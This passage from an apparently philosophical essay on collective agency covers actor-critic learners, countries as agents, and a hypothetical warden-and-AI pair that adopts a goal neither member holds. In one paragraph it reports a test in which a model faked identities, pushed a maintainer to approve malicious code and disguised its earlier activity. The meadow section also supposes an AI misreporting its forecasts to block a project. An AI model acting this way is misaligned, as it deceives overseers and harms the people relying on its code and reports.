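| After the swap | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0 |

A single agent that maximised actual reward would compare the same two sums and choose the same action, whatever the four probabilities were. So the consistency condition holds, and the pair behaves as one agent whose goal is actual reward.

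Neither part has this goal. If we freeze the critic's estimates before swapping the rewards, the actor keeps choosing action 1, even though action 0 now brings a reward twice as often. The critic adapts to the swap, but it has no preference for high rewards. If every reward disappeared, it could do its job perfectly by predicting zero each time.

The result depends on the critic being accurate about both actions. Suppose it correctly estimates 0.41 for action 0 but wrongly estimates 0.1 for action 1. The actor chooses action 0, the critic's prediction for that action is right, and neither can do better by changing alone. But a single agent that wanted reward would choose action 1, which brings a reward with probability 0.76. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case in their equations by assuming accurate estimates for both actions, which a real learner could get only by trying both often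 enough.

The pair's goal is also closer to its parts' goals than the company's goal is to its workers' goals in the pay case. The workers reject what their company sets out to do. The actor and the pair rank the actions identically as long as the critic is accurate, and differ only in which changes would make them act differently.

### Parts that share a goal can fail the test

Two agents with the same goal do not always form a group agent with that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the payoff in this table.

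| | Second chooses 0 | Second chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. But if two separate agents each expect the other to choose 0, each does best by choosing 0, and they can get stuck with a payoff of 1. The detailed model has two possible outcomes and the simpler model only one, so the pair fails the test.

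If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair passes. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first mover rationality. The result therefore depends on how the parts reason as well as on what they want. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents merges agents that share a utility into one, which they regard as an error to fix in later work.

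### Parts that never adapt

Proposition 16 of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives conditions under which a composite cannot be a non-trivial agent. Take a simpler model that is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and suppose that

1. every part that makes up a certain decision-maker in the simpler model has a fixed rule, which stays the same in every context, and
2. the translation of outcomes never merges two different situations that the decision-maker could observe.

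Then that decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent. To prove this, we take any two contexts in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, each corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model. By (1), the parts react to their observations in the same way after both interventions, and by (2), this remains true after translation. The consistency condition then implies that the decision-maker also reacts in the same way in both contexts. Since the two contexts were arbitrary, it reacts in the same way in every context.

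A thermostat shows why (2) is necessary. Suppose it turns on the heating below 18 degrees, and the simpler model records only whether a day is "cold", meaning below 20. If the weather changes so that most cold days are 15 degrees instead of 19, the heating will come on during more of the cold days. In the simpler model, the thermostat will appear to have changed its behaviour, although its rule is the same.

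A part with a fixed rule can still react to what it observes, as this thermostat does. But if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather and make the room colder. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat alone as an agent. They do count a thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently. Proposition 16 therefore excludes fewer composites than it may seem to, because it doesn't apply if even one of the relevant parts adapts, or if the system includes the training or evolution of its parts.

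### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also use their framework to measure how far a group behaves like an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much it will pollute. If a country emits *q* and the world total is *Q*, a citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The first term is the benefit of the country's own pollution, the second makes this benefit tail off, and the third is the harm from everyone's pollution. The researchers then lowered *a* for many citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

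The detailed model contains all the citizens. The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Such an agent pollutes until the gain from a little more equals the harm, so that *A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ* = 0. This gives

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

To connect the models, the researchers estimated *D*/*B* for each country and trained a neural network to predict *A*/*B* from the changes to the citizens' preferences. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on another 500. They repeated this for three voting rules:

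- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their *a*, *b* and *d*, and payments give them a reason to report truthfully. The country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen, whose preferences become the country's.

The baseline in the results is the prediction that changing the citizens' preferences has no effect on pollution.

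| | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The first result confirms what the researchers could already prove. The citizens' utilities add up to a formula of the same form as the country's, with *A* as the sum of the *a*'s, and so on. Under this rule each country fits the simpler model of an agent exactly, and the remaining error comes from the estimation.

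Median voting is a more interesting case, since nothing guarantees that a country will then have a utility of this form. But the low error is weaker evidence than it looks. If we rearrange the equation for *q*, we get

*A*/*B* = 2*q* + 2(*D*/*B*)*Q*.

For any five levels of pollution, there is therefore a set of values for *A*/*B* that produces them exactly. The neural network could set these values freely, so the assumption that countries are rational agents did not restrict what it could predict. A fairer comparison would be with a network that predicted pollution directly, with no agents in the model, which might have done just as well.

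The random dictator result is also hard to interpret. In any single draw, each country does what one of its citizens wants, so it acts on a coherent goal. The simpler model fails because that goal changes unpredictably from one draw to the next. The network could also have matched the baseline by always predicting average pollution, so some of the extra 9.3% must come from imperfect training on noisy data. Jørgensen and colleagues say the result shows how difficult it is to learn a translation for this rule.

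The paper presents the simulation as a proof of concept and calls the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule unrealistic. All the predictions concern equilibria, in which everyone has finished adjusting to everyone else, so the framework does not describe groups that are still learning or whose strategies keep cycling. The simulated countries also do not have goals that their citizens reject. Under median voting a country does roughly what its middle citizen wants, under a random dictator it does what one citizen wants, and under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule it pursues a compromise.

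### How much the translation can hide

The neural network's freedom is an instance of a general problem with causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern warn that translating interventions separately from outcomes can hide essential differences between two models, so they prefer definitions in which the translation of outcomes determines the translation of interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the translation of interventions, ω, almost unrestricted because they think any further limits should depend on the case.

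In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network maps onto any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they took untrained language models with random weights and found translations under which the models perfectly matched an algorithm for a grammatical task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes from this that, without limits on the translation, every network that meets some minimal conditions implements every algorithm. These results are a good reason to fix the permitted translations before testing a composite, though they concern algorithms and so do not prove that every group passes as an agent with every goal. The actor-critic result avoids the problem of unrestricted translations because its translations leave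 the actions, states and rewards unchanged.

Even with a fixed translation, a constant goal, which makes an agent indifferent between all outcomes, fits any behaviour because every action is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that attributing such a goal to something leads to no false predictions, but also to no informative ones. Their definition of a non-trivial agent excludes only things that never change how they react. A mouse that changed direction at random intervals of the experimenter's dial and ignored the cheese would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant goal. To exclude it, we have to require a goal that rules out some behaviour.

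Several informative goals may also fit equally well. If the cheese is always on the right, we can't tell whether the mouse wants the cheese or the right-hand square until we move the cheese. Similarly, if state 1 always brought the higher reward, we could not tell whether an actor-critic learner was pursuing reward or state 1. We can therefore attribute a specific goal to a composite only if our interventions distinguish it from the other goals that fit.

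### Comparison with List and Pettit

List and Pettit require an agent to have representations and goals, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues require only that something behave as if it were pursuing a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It starts from Kenton and colleagues' definition but also requires an "outcome model", meaning that the system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The actor-critic learner meets this condition because the critic's estimates represent that relation.

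In economics textbooks, an idealised competitive market reaches the prices and quantities that maximise the combined gains of buyers and sellers. A model with a single agent who wants to maximise those gains could predict how the market responds when costs fall or tastes change. The market might therefore pass the formal test, though List and Pettit would not call it an agent, and it's hard to say which of its states would be beliefs.

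The formal test is stricter in another respect. List and Pettit's robot stands bottles upright wherever they fall, but by a fixed programme. If someone rewired its wheels so that "forwards" became "backwards", it would roll away from the bottles. Unless the robot could learn, or we included its designers in the system, it would not be a non-trivial agent. The same may be true of an ant colony whose ants all follow fixed routines.

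These differences matter less than whether successful prediction is enough for having a goal. *Explaining collective agency* rejects the view that an interpreter can treat a collective as a black box, and defends an "internalist" alternative that takes account of individual members' intentional states. Suppose the diner follows the instructions of a friend who wants him to have the best-tasting dinner, instead of a critic who cares only about accuracy. He might choose the same dinner as he would with the critic after every change to the menu, and the same simple model would predict his choice. But only the pair with the friend includes someone who has the goal. To tell the two pairs apart, we have to intervene on each member separately, as we did by freezing the critic's estimates.

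## Whether a human and an AI together could hold a goal that neither holds

Suppose a warden and an AI system run a nature reserve together. The AI reads the water gauges, forecasts floods and works the sluice gates, while the warden decides what to plant and whom to hire. We need to know how many agents there are before we can ask whether the pair has a goal that neither of them has. They may be the two members of a small group agent. Or the warden may be the only agent, either because the AI is her tool or because it has become part of her, as a hearing aid perhaps does for someone who has worn it for years.

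### Group, tool or extended person

In his paper on AI, List argues that companies and AI systems are alike in an important way, because both can be agents without being human. His three conditions for agency do not specify what an agent is made of, so living tissue, electronic circuits or an organisation of people can meet them. List calls a group agent a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware, and he expects new technologies to blur the boundaries between these kinds of hardware. If he is right, being part person and part machine should not by itself prevent a pair from being an agent.

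List does not say what a person and an AI form when they work together, and he mentions drones with remote human pilots only to set such hybrids aside. But he distinguishes the people who constitute a group agent from the designers of an AI system, who usually only cause it to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist without being parts of the adult. So building the AI does not by itself make its designers members of the pair at the reserve. If the AI is a member, however, its states help determine what the pair believes and wants.

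Only some AIs are candidates for holding such a goal with a human. List thinks that some weaker systems are better seen as advanced tools, and a program that only displays water levels is surely one of them. The warden and the program together then have only the warden's goals, just as Andric's car and driver presumably have only the driver's.

Suppose that the warden consults the AI's records as readily as her own memory and acts on them without question. Someone might say that the records have become part of her memory. If so, a plan that is stored there and guides her actions is her plan, even if she could not state it with the AI switched off. It would then be a mistake to conclude that the pair has a goal she lacks, because that would count the AI as part of the pair but not as part of her.

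A group could also have both human and artificial members. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, expects companies such as Boeing to employ artificial agents as engineers, managers and inspectors. Storrs-Fox uses an analogy to argue against seeing the human staff as the group agent and the AI systems as its equipment. The left-handed employees of a company probably don't form a group agent that excludes the right-handed ones, because they coordinate only as part of the whole company and have no goals as a set. Replacing every right-handed employee with an AI agent would hardly change that.

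This answer works less well for a pair, because the warden is an agent with or without the AI, whereas the left-handed employees are not an agent without their colleagues. One can therefore always describe the pair as one person with elaborate equipment. The best reason to reject that description would be that the pair is guided by a goal she does not have. The announcement of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop in Oxford, still listed as an open question whether AI systems could be members of group agents.

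### If the AI has no attitudes

Philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have beliefs and goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) surveys their positions. On what Fourie calls the standard view, agency requires mental states that cause intentional action. Others treat agency as a matter of degree and look for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Enactivists ground agency in biology and set stricter conditions. They require an agent to maintain its own boundary, derive its norms from what it needs to keep existing, and regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to large language models and concluded that current ones are not agents.

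List's conditions require much less, and some recent behaviour seems to meet them. Fourie cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This change of methods looks like purposive flexibility, though Fourie treats the incident only as anecdotal evidence.

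If the AI has no attitudes, it cannot hold any goal, just as the warden's boots cannot, so the AI's half of "neither of them holds the goal" is trivially true. The remaining question is whether a system made of one person and some machinery can have a goal that the person lacks.

Some cases in which a human and an AI seem to pursue a goal that neither holds can be explained without treating the pair as an agent. The AI's supplier might have trained it to recommend the supplier's own pumps, so that the reserve buys far more pumps than the warden would have wanted. In that case the supplier holds the goal. Or the warden might have a rule that she opens the gates whenever a gauge passes a certain mark. One morning the gauge passes the mark and she opens them, even though she thinks the gauge is faulty. The system does something she thinks mistaken, but it does so because she is keeping to her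 own policy.

The question is more interesting if the AI has states that play the role of beliefs, because the pair then has to combine two sets of opinions. The argument below assumes List and Pettit's functionalism and uses "believes" for such states. Anyone who rejects that assumption can read "the AI believes" as "the AI's output is", but the pair will then look much like the warden and her gauge.

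### Going along with the pair

In Pettit's account, people form a group agent only through acquiescence, which means knowingly playing their parts. An AI might do something similar if it has a state that represents what its forecasts are for and continues to supply them. We could test whether this state has any effect by telling the AI that someone will use its forecasts to flood a neighbour's house. A gauge would give the same reading whatever we told it, but if the AI withholds its forecasts or warns somebody, it takes account of what its contribution leads to, and its ordinary cooperation looks like acquiescence.

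But perhaps the AI does not need to acquiesce. Pettit bases the requirement on how people think of their own conduct, and he does not apply it to ants. His reasoning seems to allow a mixed case, in which the human acquiesces and the machine contributes as an ant does, although he does not discuss one.

A human might be a member without knowing it, though it is harder to see how, and Pettit assumes it is impossible. One possible case is a runner whose phone plays songs that match her average pace so far. She falls into step with the beat without noticing. When a hill slows her down, the music brings her back up to speed, and on the way down it slows her. Together they keep a steady pace, although she only wants to enjoy the run and the app only matches songs to a number.

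Since she does not foresee that she is contributing to a steady pace, she is not a member of a group agent in Pettit's sense. She and the app might still form an agent in the way a colony does. They probably don't, because their coupling works by only one means, regardless of what she knows. If the battery dies, neither of them looks for another way to keep the pace steady. An app that also changed her route and starting time, and switched between these methods when one failed, would be much more flexible, but then the app itself would seem to have the goal.

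### Why two members differ from three

Three people who answer yes or no always produce a majority, so majority voting can fail them only when questions are logically connected. Two people have no majority whenever they disagree, even on a single question. If one accepts *p* and the other accepts ¬*p*, the pair cannot reach a consistent answer while treating both members alike (anonymity) and both propositions alike (systematicity).

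Even splits are less common in larger groups. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, two members would split evenly on half of all questions, ten members on about a quarter, and a hundred members on about 8 per cent.

A pair that disagrees and has to act therefore needs a boss, a tie-break or a division of labour. The divided-premise procedure is one way to divide the labour. List calls it the "distributed premise-based procedure" in *Group knowledge and group rationality* and describes it for large groups, in which several specialists vote on each premise. In a pair, one specialist decides each premise.

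These arrangements differ in whether they can produce a goal that both members reject. Suppose the pair should adopt a goal *c* if and only if *p* and *q* are both true. Each member can hold four combinations of opinions about *p* and *q*, so the pair can hold 16.

| What happens when the members disagree | Members have equal weight? | Same rule for every proposition? | Combinations in which the pair adopts *c* though both reject it |
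|---|---|---|---|
| The pair takes no view | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| One member decides everything | No | Yes | 0 |
| A tie on a premise counts as no | Yes | No | 0 |
| A tie on a premise counts as yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Each member settles one premise | No | No | 1 |

Under tie-breaks and under the division of labour, the pair derives its view of *c* from its views of the premises. If one member accepts only *p* and the other only *q*, a tie-break in favour of yes leads the pair to accept both premises and so to adopt *c*. The division of labour has the same effect if each member is in charge of the premise it accepts.

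The conflict is not peculiar to this agenda. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, proved that any group of two or more runs into it if at least two members each have the final say on some question and the questions are connected. For a pair, the proof takes three steps:

1. Give one member the final say on *p* and the other the final say on *q*. Because the questions are connected, there is a set *Y* of further propositions that is consistent with *p* and consistent with *q*, but not with both together. (If *p* and *q* imply *c*, *Y* can be the single proposition "not *c*". For some agendas, the argument uses ¬*p* or ¬*q* instead.)
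2. Let the first member accept *p* and everything in *Y*, and let the second accept *q* and everything in *Y*. Both members are then consistent.
3. The pair has to accept *p* and *q*, because the members in charge of them do. If it also had to accept whatever both members accept, it would accept *Y* too and contradict itself.

A consistent pair that divides its questions this way must therefore sometimes decline to accept something both members accept. If it has to answer every question, it will then accept the opposite.

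Dietrich and List also apply the result to desires, with an example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen. Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants both to read it. Prude wants neither to read it, but if Lewd reads it, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd is learning. Each decides about his own reading, so Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. Both reject this combination, since both want Prude to read the book if Lewd does.

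Accepting a proposition doesn't give this pair a goal that neither member has, because a pair has a goal only if it acts on the result of its procedure and keeps acting on it. The outcome here is more like a traffic jam than a goal. If Prude became curious and opened his copy, nothing in the pair would try to take it away from him.

### The meadow

The warden and the AI can form such a pair. What follows is an invented case, and the conclusions about it go beyond anything List, Dietrich or Pettit claims. The reserve has a hay meadow, and its rules require the pair to turn the meadow into a wetland if and only if two things are true:

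- *p*: The meadow would stay wet all year if someone blocked the ditches.
- *q*: A wetland there would be better for wildlife than the hay.

The AI settles *p* because it has ten years of gauge readings, and the warden settles *q* because she knows the birds and plants. But each also has an opinion about the other's question. The warden thinks the soil is too sandy to hold water, and the AI has a model based on old species counts that favours the hay.

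| | *p*: Would it stay wet? | *q*: Would a wetland be better? | *c*: Make a wetland? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes (settles this) | No | No |
| Warden | No | Yes (settles this) | No |
| Pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The warden and the AI would each keep the hay if they decided alone. Together they adopt the wetland, although neither has answered dishonestly or made a mistake in logic. Pettit's pay case needed three workers and three premises to reach such a result, whereas this one needs only two participants and two premises. The result also depends on who answers which question. If the warden settled *p* and the AI settled *q*, both answers would be no, and the pair would keep the hay.

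### When both members see the conflict

So far, the warden may not know that the AI's model favours the hay, and the AI may have no record of what she thinks about the soil. If the pair's goal depended on this ignorance, it could easily collapse once they shared their views. Suppose they do share them. They could then withdraw the pair's judgment on *p*, which would leave the pair with exactly the warden's opinions, or its judgment on *q*, which would leave it with the AI's. They keep a goal that both reject only if they keep both premises.

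They might have good reason to do so. Dietrich and List point out that when the questions are factual, the choice between trusting the experts and following a unanimous opinion depends on which is more likely to be right. Suppose that each member is right 90 per cent of the time about its own question and 60 per cent of the time about the other's, that all their errors are independent, and that each premise was as likely as not to begin with. The AI accepts *p* and the warden rejects it, so the probability of *p* is

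(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.857.

The same is true of *q*, so the probability that both premises are true is about 0.857 × 0.857 ≈ 0.73. The wetland is probably the right choice, although both members reject it. If each were instead right 80 per cent of the time about the other's question, the probability would fall to about 0.48.

But the figures that justify the pair's decision also give its members a reason to change their minds. If the warden accepts that the AI's forecasts are right nine times out of ten and that her own guesses about the soil are much less reliable, she should now believe that the meadow would stay wet. She then accepts both premises and therefore supports the wetland. The AI should revise its view of *q* in the same way. Once both have done this, the pair no longer has a goal that its members lack.

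The pair therefore continues to differ from its members only if something prevents the members from learning from each other. The warden may think the forecasts less reliable than the reserve's rules assume, and it may be impossible to update the AI's species model before next year. Each then goes on rejecting the wetland while knowing what the other thinks. This can happen, and people often work under procedures that give their colleagues' judgment more weight than they would. But it requires a lasting disagreement about who is reliable, as well as the original one about the meadow.

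Dietrich and List describe two attitudes that prevent the conflict, even if only one member has one of them. A member who defers adopts the other member's judgment on that member's question. If the warden defers to the AI about water, she accepts *c*. A member who is agnostic has no opinion on the other member's question. If the warden has no idea whether the meadow would stay wet, she has no opinion on *c* either, so she lacks the pair's goal without rejecting it. The meadow case requires a human with firm opinions about a question she has left to the AI, but someone who consults an AI about a subject she knows little about will probably defer or be agnostic.

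### Refusing and misreporting

The warden can presumably stop the project, and Pettit insists that the members of a group agent remain ultimately in charge. If she is disposed to use this right whenever she thinks a project is mistaken, the pair will never pursue anything she rejects. Dietrich and List consider a similar arrangement, in which a member's right to settle a question lapses if it conflicts with what everyone accepts. But if the warden would use her right only in emergencies, such as a flood or a fraud, the pair still has its goal.

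The warden does more than allow the project to go ahead. A large company can turn to another employee if one refuses, but here only she can sign the contract for the digger. She must sign it intentionally, and she knows what the digger is for. In a thin sense, then, the wetland becomes one of her goals, because she has agreed to help bring it about, but she still does not judge the project worth doing.

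Either member could also defeat the project by answering dishonestly instead of openly refusing. Each member's answer settles a premise by itself, whereas one dishonest vote in a company with hundreds of workers rarely changes anything. If the AI has the goal of saving the hay, it can forecast that the meadow would dry out in July, and if the warden wants to save it, she can report that a wetland would be bad for the birds. The pair adopts the wetland only if both answer honestly while expecting a result they oppose.

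An AI that aimed only at accurate forecasts would answer honestly, but it would not care what happened to the meadow. Its species model would still favour the hay, but the digger's arrival would not frustrate any of the AI's own goals. So the pair's goal is most secure when it conflicts least with the members' own goals. The reserve could reduce the temptation to answer dishonestly by collecting the answers before either member knows what depends on them, as large organisations often do without intending to.

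### Finding other means

Suppose the pair blocks the ditches with dams and a storm washes the dams away. If the pair stops there, it had only a plan to build some dams. If the pair tries something else, such as raising the bed of the stream, it has the goal of making a wetland.

The flexibility that makes the wetland a goal, and not just an accident or a fixed policy, may also mean that one of the members holds that goal. Suppose the AI searches for ways to keep the meadow wet and tries another whenever one fails. On a functionalist account, the AI then has the goal of keeping the meadow wet, whatever its species model favours. If the warden does the searching instead, she has that goal.

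The pair can avoid this by dividing the search. A contractor offers a catalogue of works, including dams, pipes and earth banks. The AI forecasts the water level each would produce, and aims only to be accurate. The warden orders the cheapest works forecast to reach the level in the plan, as the purchasing rules require. After the storm the forecasts change, and so does her order. Although the AI has no preference for a wet meadow and the warden is following a spending rule, together they keep finding ways to make the meadow wet, much as Jørgensen and colleagues' actor and critic pursue a reward that neither pursues alone.

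The warden will still know what she is ordering the pipes for, but in Pettit's terms she may bring about the wetland knowingly without aiming at it, like the climber who accepts a risk to her health. The pair's flexibility is also limited, because if the catalogue contains nothing suitable, the AI has nothing to recommend and the warden has nothing to buy. A pair that then looked for another contractor would be more clearly an agent, but again, either somebody would have to take on that search or it would have to come from a further division of labour.

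Even if the pair passes all these tests, its goal is only a means to an end. The reserve wants a wetland because it would be better for wildlife, and the warden wants what is better for wildlife too. We could change *q* to "a wetland there is worth having for its own sake", so that the pair would pursue the wetland as a final end. But then, like the heritage society with its chapel, the pair would be applying a general standard to a case where neither member thinks it is met. Whoever wrote the rules could also give the pair a final end that neither member shares, but then that person holds it or once did. The divided-premise procedure does not by itself create a new final end.

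### Goals and blame

Even if the pair can hold a goal of its own, it may not be to blame for what it does. A dog presumably has goals, but as Storrs-Fox points out, most of us would not think it morally guilty for dirtying a carpet, because it cannot understand morality. Many philosophers think the same of current AI systems. Storrs-Fox argues that a group of humans and AIs can still understand morality through its human members, but that it is culpable for an action only if it could have applied that understanding to the action. This requires humans to play the right part in bringing the action about.

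Storrs-Fox does not say exactly what that part is, but the meadow case suggests that it could depend on how the questions are divided. The warden settles what would be better for the reserve's wildlife, the closest thing to a moral question in the decision. If she settled only the hydrology and left the value of the wetland to the AI, the pair could still pursue the same goal by the same means, but it would be much less clear that anyone's moral grasp had shaped that goal.

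Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reject the idea, which they attribute to Neuhäuser, that a group of humans and machines can be morally responsible. They argue that a robot lacks the autonomy that responsibility requires because it was engineered, even if it has every capacity of a moral agent. They add that if it cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible either. Their argument would not rule out a human and an AI having a goal together, because List and Pettit's conditions for agency include nothing about how an agent acquired its capacities.

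### Pairs in which one member's goal prevails

Most pairs of a person and an AI are probably simpler than the one at the reserve. When someone asks an AI to book the cheapest train, the pair's goal is hers. Pettit says we could describe a group under a dictator as one individual with extra power, and this description fits this pair even better, since the AI may have no other wishes to overrule. The goal may also be the AI's. If the AI at the reserve always ranks its favourite plan first, and the warden always approves the top plan, the pair pursues the AI's goal, though she may believe she is in charge.

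In each of these pairs somebody holds the goal, even if somebody else does not know about it. We can distinguish them from the pair in the meadow case by asking what each pair would do if one opinion changed. A pair that simply followed the warden would keep the hay, because she thinks the meadow would dry out, and would switch to the wetland as soon as she changed her mind about that. The pair with the divided procedure is already making a wetland, whatever she thinks about the soil. But it would abandon the project if she changed her mind about the wildlife, or if the AI changed its forecast of the water. Under the divided procedure, each member's opinion matters directly, but only on the question assigned to it, whereas when the goal belongs to one member, the other's opinions matter only by changing that member's mind.

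## What has been observed in human-AI pairs and groups of AI agents

The meadow case is invented, so it shows only that a pair could have a goal that both its members reject. Researchers have also studied real people working with AI systems and real groups of AI agents. A pair or group can change simply because its members have changed, which may explain some results that at first look like evidence of a collective mind. If a warden becomes more pessimistic about floods after a year of using a program that makes pessimistic forecasts, the pair will plan more cautiously, but her own opinion explains the change. To bear on group agency, a study has to find a judgment or goal in the pair or group that it does not find in the members.

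### Biases that grow between people and AI

In experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that small human biases can grow when they pass through an AI system and back to people (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*). In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them sadder. The network labelled 65 per cent of them "more sad".

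The network probably exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. A program that can learn nothing from the faces can match 53 per cent of those answers by always choosing "more sad". To check this explanation, the researchers trained the network on correct answers with 3 per cent switched to "more sad", and it copied the bias without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

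New participants then judged faces alone for 150 trials and, on average, showed no bias. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. The main result was that their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for each face, also drifted towards "more sad". Three further groups of 50 saw either the same network's answers under a false label or answers from people.

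| Source of the answers shown | What the researchers told participants | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | It was an AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | It was a person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | It was an AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | It was a person | No significant change (average 51.5%) | |

This shows a change in the human member, since the network already had the bias and the participants came to share it, though less strongly. Quinton could accept this, because he allowed that a group believes something when its members do. The bias would be an attitude of the pair that both members lack only if the pair acted on it while neither the person nor the network had it when judging separately.

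The experiment also had no feedback loop within any one pair, because different people supplied the training answers and later learned from the network, and the network did not change while people used it. The participant gave the final answer on every trial, so if the pair had an answer at all, it was the participant's.

A second experiment did combine the two answers. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and to decide how much weight to give their own estimate and how much to give an algorithm's. If *w* is the weight on the person's estimate *h*, and *a* is the algorithm's estimate, the joint estimate is

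*wh* + (1 − *w*)*a*.

If the person estimates 53, the AI estimates 73, and the person's estimate has a weight of 0.4, the joint estimate is 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 73 = 65, which neither proposed. But it is an aggregate attitude, like the average of two rain forecasts. A weighted average always lies between the two estimates, so if both members think most of the dots are moving right, the joint estimate will be that most are moving right too. Averaging cannot give a pair a yes-or-no answer that both members reject, as the divided-premise procedure can.

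Here too the algorithm changed the participants' own estimates. One algorithm put the figure about 25 points too high, and people who worked with it went from overestimating it by 0.6 points on average to overestimating it by 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally large. People can therefore acquire a judgment from an AI without noticing, but they still hold it themselves, just as someone can still believe something after forgetting which newspaper convinced her of it.

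The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed White men. Participants were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing such pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

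*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a later work on AI and mental health, treats these results as established and cites them as evidence that AI can shape human judgment over time. For the same point, it cites a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering answers from AI can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and more inclined to trust and depend on the AI. This finding is closer to a change in goals, since it concerns what people are willing to do, but the change is again in the person rather than the pair.

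### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025) asks in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* when a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. In his experiment, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a game in which each picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

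Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents pick 13, the total is 130, and if they all move up to 14, it is 140. Agents that reason identically will go back and forth between these totals. They can reach 137 only if they pick different numbers, for instance if three pick 13 and seven pick 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and advised the agents to keep halving the range of possible numbers. The second added a persona for each agent, with a name, an occupation and a character. The third kept the personas and told each agent to consider what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

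To detect coordination, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Imagine that two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights up if the coins differ. One coin tells us nothing about the lamp, but the two together settle whether it is lit. In the same way, the information that two agents' present guesses carry about their next guesses divides into four parts:

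total = only in the first + only in the second + redundant + synergistic.

The redundant part is the information we could get from either guess alone. Riedl calculated the synergistic part for every pair of agents in a group and took the median.

He used a second measure for the group as a whole. Let *V*ₜ be the gap between the total and the target in round *t*, let *X*ₖ,ₜ be how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target, and let *I*(*A*; *B*) be how much *A* tells us about *B*. The score is

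*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

A positive score means that the group's current error contains more information about its next error than the agents' separate guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added up. Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data.

About 32 per cent of the groups showed significant synergy between pairs, but only about 3.5 per cent did on the whole-group measure. Chance alone would normally produce 5 per cent, so the evidence comes from tests that pool all the groups, which were highly significant. The results also depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, pairwise synergy appeared under the first two prompts but not the third with one correction for chance, and only under the third with a stricter correction.

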